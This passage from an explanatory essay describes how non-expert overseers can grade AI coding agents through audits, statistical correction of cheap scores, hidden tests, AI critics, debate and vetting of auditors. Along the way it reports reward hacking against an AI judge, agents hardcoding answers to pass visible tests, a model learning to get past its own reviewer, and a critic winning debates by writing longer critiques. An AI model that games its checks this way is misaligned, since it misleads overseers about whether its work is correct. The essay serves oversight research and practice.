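| Share of flaws recognized | Chance of finding at least one | Possible flaw rate after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 87% | Up to 3% |
| 65% (SQL injection) | 73% | Up to 4.5% |
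| 21% (negative vacation days) | 35% | Up to 14% |

Paid auditors should do better than these participants, who didn't know at first that the study was about security. But when Braz and colleagues told the 80 people who had missed the flaw that there was one, only 20 found it.

Auditors can also report flaws that don't exist. If two of 100 changes are flawed and auditors wrongly flag 5% of the sound ones, they will report about five false flaws and at most two real ones. To tell them apart, the overseer can ask for a demonstration, such as a series of clicks that makes an online shop charge a customer twice. The overseer can check this without reading code, but auditors can't demonstrate in the same way that code is hard to maintain.

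Audits can be used to grade the agent, but they leave most of the flaws in the code. If 2% of 5,000 changes are flawed, a random sample of 100 changes will include only about two of the 100 flawed ones. Audits are also nearly useless against very rare disasters. If one change in 10,000 could bankrupt the company, a sample of 100 has a 1% chance of including it.

### Correcting a cheap score

The overseer can combine audits with a score that every change already has, such as its test result. Suppose 80% of changes pass the tests. Experts examine 100 passes and 50 failures, and would accept 50% of the passes and 10% of the failures. The estimated share of acceptable changes is:

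0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42%

The margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.8² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 100 + 0.2² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 50) ≈ 8 percentage points

The true share is probably between 34% and 50%, far below the 80% on the dashboard. The overseer can calculate this range without reading any code.

The general method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). It works with any cheap score, including an AI reviewer's rating. In the form given in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the calculation is:

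estimate = λ × (average score of unaudited changes) + average of (expert verdict − λ × score) for audited changes

λ sets how much weight the cheap score gets. Suppose a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, 80% of the unaudited changes pass, and experts examine 150 changes chosen at random. By chance, 86% of those 150 passed, and the experts accept 45% of them. With λ at 0.4, the estimate is:

0.4 × 0.80 + (0.45 − 0.4 × 0.86) ≈ 43%

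The audited sample happened to contain too many passing changes, which experts accept more often, so the method lowers the estimate a little.

For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the cheap score is badly biased, because the audited changes reveal the bias. A poor choice of λ makes the estimate less precise, though. With 150 random audits, thousands of unaudited changes and the acceptance rates above, the margins are:

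| λ | Use of the test results | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignored | 7.9 points |
| 0.4 | Best weight | 7.5 points |
| 1 | Full weight | 8.4 points |

Giving the tests full weight is worse than ignoring them. *PPI++* (2023) describes a method that chooses the tests' weight, λ, from the data and is essentially never worse than using the audits alone.

Even with the best weight, the tests save only about 16 of the 150 audits, because half of the passing changes are unacceptable. If experts accepted 95% of passes and 5% of failures, 40 audits with the test results would be as precise as 150 without them. A company with a limited budget can use the formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) to decide how many changes to audit and how many to score with tests alone.

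All of this assumes that the experts' verdicts are correct. Experts can be too strict, as METR's maintainers seem to have been with some human-written changes, and no formula can correct an error that all the experts share.

### Why the correction expires

The acceptance rates of 50% for passes and 10% for failures apply to one agent under one set of incentives. Suppose the shop starts choosing agents by their pass rate. The new agent passes 95% of tasks, but experts would accept only 40% of its passes and, as before, 10% of its failures. The old rates give an estimate of 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 48%, which looks like a six-point improvement on the previous agent's 42%. The true figure is 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 38.5%, a drop of 3.5 points.

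In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of decay at Google DeepMind. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker AI judge approved its answers. As training went on, the judge approved more answers while fewer were correct, and its verdicts became steadily less reliable. A correction for the judge's errors calculated at the start of training would soon have overestimated how many answers were correct.

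An overseer needs new audits whenever the model, its instructions or the rewards change. Suppliers may update a model without saying much about it, so it is safer to audit continuously. Auditing twelve randomly chosen code changes a week adds up to about 150 a quarter.

### Waiting to see what goes wrong

Grading an agent by delayed outcomes takes less expert time. The overseer tracks how often developers undo the agent's changes, how many incidents follow, and how long later work on the same code takes. These measures can reveal poor maintainability, which tests miss. However, customers may suffer the failures before the overseer learns of them, and the company may have replaced the agent by the time the figures are available.

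Studies disagree about how long agents' code lasts, and much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 projects. It analyzed the same lines in 88 ways, varying choices such as whether to count each line or each pull request.

For the agent Devin, the result depended on how the analysis was done. In comparisons across projects, 15 of 22 analyses found that developers changed Devin's code sooner than human code when each line counted as independent evidence. But one commit often changes many lines of a project at once. When Rahman and colleagues allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 analyses still found a difference, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random. Comparisons within the same project found no difference. Results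 were more consistent across analyses for agents that work under closer human supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot. Developers tended to leave these agents' code unchanged for longer than human code.

Even a reliable survival figure is hard to interpret. Developers may change code because it is faulty or because customers want more from it, and they may leave it alone because it works, because nobody uses it or because they are afraid to change it. Keyword rules applied to developers' messages are poor at sorting these reasons. They scored 0.38 against human labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, while AI models scored about 0.7, roughly the level of agreement between two people.

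Assigning blame is harder still. Suppose an agent adds a fourth card type to the online shop by copying the payment routine from the 300-line fix, but leaves out the timer that ignores a second click. Customers pay twice again. The records show that this agent made the last change, though much of the fault lies with whoever wrote a fix that needed a separate copy for each card. Automatic tracing doesn't settle such cases. Rahman and colleagues cite a finding that the standard method for tracing bugs gives different results for 6% to 13% of bug fixes, depending only on how the software compares two versions of a file.

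A company can avoid some of this by assigning work at random. If it uses two agents, it can toss a coin for each program to decide which agent does all the work on it for a year. Every incident and every hour of repair then counts against the agent in charge, and nobody has to trace the fault to a particular line. But with ten programs, the result will be noisy, because one troublesome program could decide it. The company also has to discount problems that a program already had.

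### Keeping some tests secret

Another option is to have experts write two sets of tests and show the agent only one. *SpecBench* (2026) does this for agents that build whole programs. In a database task, the visible tests check separately whether the program can select records, join tables and group results. The hidden tests combine these features, as real users would. The benchmark then calculates:

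gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

If an agent passes 98% of the visible tests and 70% of the hidden ones, a manager can read the 28-point gap without knowing anything about databases.

An agent can pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones because it made an honest mistake, as *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out, so the gap doesn't prove that the agent cheated. That study therefore counted a program as cheating only if it copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers that would pass them. A buyer may not care about the difference, since the program fails in realistic use either way. But an honest mistake calls for clearer instructions or a better agent, while cheating is a reason to change what the company rewards.

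Hidden tests become less secret over time, because if the overseer tells a supplier which ones failed, the supplier can prepare the agent for them. The overseer can slow this down by reporting only the total score, and experts can write some new tests each quarter. A customer can't check what a supplier used in training, so only tests that never leave the customer's company are reliably secret.

OpenAI separates the checks it uses in training from the AI reviewer it gives to developers. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain that a training check should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it raises false alarms, but developers would soon ignore a reviewer that raised so many. They also warn that a model trained hard to please one checker may learn habits that make later review worse. The separation is incomplete, because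 the same underlying model writes and reviews the code. To see whether the model is learning to get past its own reviewer, they compared how often the reviewer's comments led to changes. This happened 46% of the time for AI-written pull requests and 53% for human-written ones, rates they consider similar.

### AI critics and debate

A critic is an AI model that looks for faults in another model's work and explains them. According to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), McAleese and colleagues found in 2024 that trained critics caught more bugs in AI-written code than people working without help. The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, but a person working with a critic reported fewer of these than the critic alone. The rate of false alarms still varies widely between models. In a test of hardware code cited in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*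 (2026), twelve current models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other before a judge who knows less than they do. The researchers hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than defending one, so the judge could follow the dispute without being able to solve the problem. Studies usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer.

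Debate showed promising early results when the debaters had information the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), people who couldn't see the text they were asked about answered correctly 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with neither. But an overseer of coding agents has a different problem, because they can usually see the code but can't understand it.

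The first 2026 results on code were discouraging. In February, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons on programming and reasoning tasks. In one programming setup, an AI judge endorsed 30% of incorrect solutions when it saw only the solutions, and 90% when it also read a debate about them. When both debaters were wrong, the judge tended to decide as if one of them had to be right.

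A later version of debate, in which one model proposes a solution and a critic agrees or disagrees, did better. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested three pairs of models on 976 programming problems. Debate clearly improved the judge's verdicts in one pair and made no measurable difference in the other two. It also helped both pairs that worked on logic puzzles. In the three pairs that benefited, the judge endorsed wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points.

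Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. They tested five pairs of models, so this is a reasonable hypothesis rather than an established rule. They also found that a single critique gave most of the benefit, so an overseer may not need a long debate.

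A critic can easily know more about code than a manager who can't program, but it is harder for the critic to make claims that the manager can check. For example, the manager can't check "this function doesn't release its lock", but can check "double-click 'Pay' with a gift card and the shop charges you twice". An overseer could therefore ask critics for steps that anyone can try, and send the remaining claims to an expert.

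There is little evidence on human judges who can't program. *NYU Code Debates Update Postmortem* describes two pilots in which five such people decided which of two outputs a short program would produce. The researchers dropped the project because the AI models argued too badly for wrong answers. One model contradicted itself about whether even numbers are more likely to be palindromes, and a judge noticed without needing to understand the code. The pilots can't show whether people would recognize a wrong answer if a model argued for it persuasively, and nobody seems to have repeated them with current models.

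The best recent evidence on non-experts comes from a study of science and technology topics. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people choose between two statements before and after reading a debate. Debate raised their accuracy from 41% to 58%, while a single adviser didn't improve it. Guessing would get 50%, so 58% is far too low for approving payment code. A weighted vote of several judges reached 65%. AI judges benefited less consistently than people, and some became less accurate.

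Debate may also keep scores reliable for longer during training. When Kenton and colleagues added a critic to their mathematics experiment, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was about two points higher. This worked only because they limited the length of the critiques. Without a limit, the critic learned to win by writing more, whether or not the solution was wrong.

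### Choosing the experts

Every method so far assumes that the overseer can find good experts, but someone who can't judge code can't easily judge a code auditor. The overseer can start with credentials, but a degree or certificate shows that someone once passed an exam, not that they will work carefully or report honestly.

A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat found that certified auditors often reported false results. Industrial plants there hired and paid their own pollution auditors, who needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years. In the experiment, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), independent agencies repeated the auditors' measurements. Under the usual system, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant met the standard.

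For a randomly chosen half of the 473 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a common fund. They also had other experts repeat a random 20% of the readings without warning and, in the second year, tied auditors' pay to accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants reduced their pollution. Auditors who worked under both the old and new systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so at least part of the difference came from their incentives rather than their skill. The researchers introduced all the changes together, so we can't tell which mattered most.

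An overseer of coding agents could copy most of this without any technical knowledge. The supplier of the agent shouldn't choose or pay the auditor, and a second expert should repeat some of the audits. The overseer can also check the price. In Gujarat, an audit often cost less than taking the measurements would have, which suggested that nobody had taken them all. Similarly, a code auditor who charges for ten minutes per change probably isn't reading much of the code. But experts can disagree about code quality more than instruments disagree about smoke, so a conflicting second audit is weaker evidence of dishonesty for code than for pollution.

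Reputation helps if earlier clients could tell a good audit from a bad one, but many lacked the expertise too and know only whether something broke afterwards. Liability gives the auditor a reason to be careful, but it works only if someone can establish that a competent auditor would have noticed the fault, and if the auditor can pay for the damage. It also encourages auditors to flag everything, unless they are penalized for false alarms as well.

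Agreement between independent auditors is more useful, provided the overseer counts the right thing. Two auditors who each approve 95% of changes at random will agree about 90% of the time. The overlap in the faults they find is more informative. Suppose A finds 20 real faults, B finds 15 in the same changes, and 10 are on both lists. B caught half of A's faults, so B probably catches about half of all faults, and the total is about:

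20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together they found 25, so about five remain. (Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way.)

The calculation fails if some faults are hard for every auditor to find. Suppose there are 20 easy faults, which each auditor catches 90% of the time, and 20 hard ones, which each catches 10% of the time. Each auditor finds about 20 faults, and about 16 of these are found by both. The formula gives a total of about 24, so the auditors seem to have found nearly everything, but about 16 faults remain. Auditors with the same training are especially likely to miss the same faults, which is a drawback of the common standards that clan control depends on.

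The overseer can also test candidates on bugs that customers have already found. The shop could give each candidate the payment code from before anyone noticed the double charge, and hire those who find the problem. It can't use this test to learn whether they would notice the file of card details, because nobody at the shop knows the file exists.
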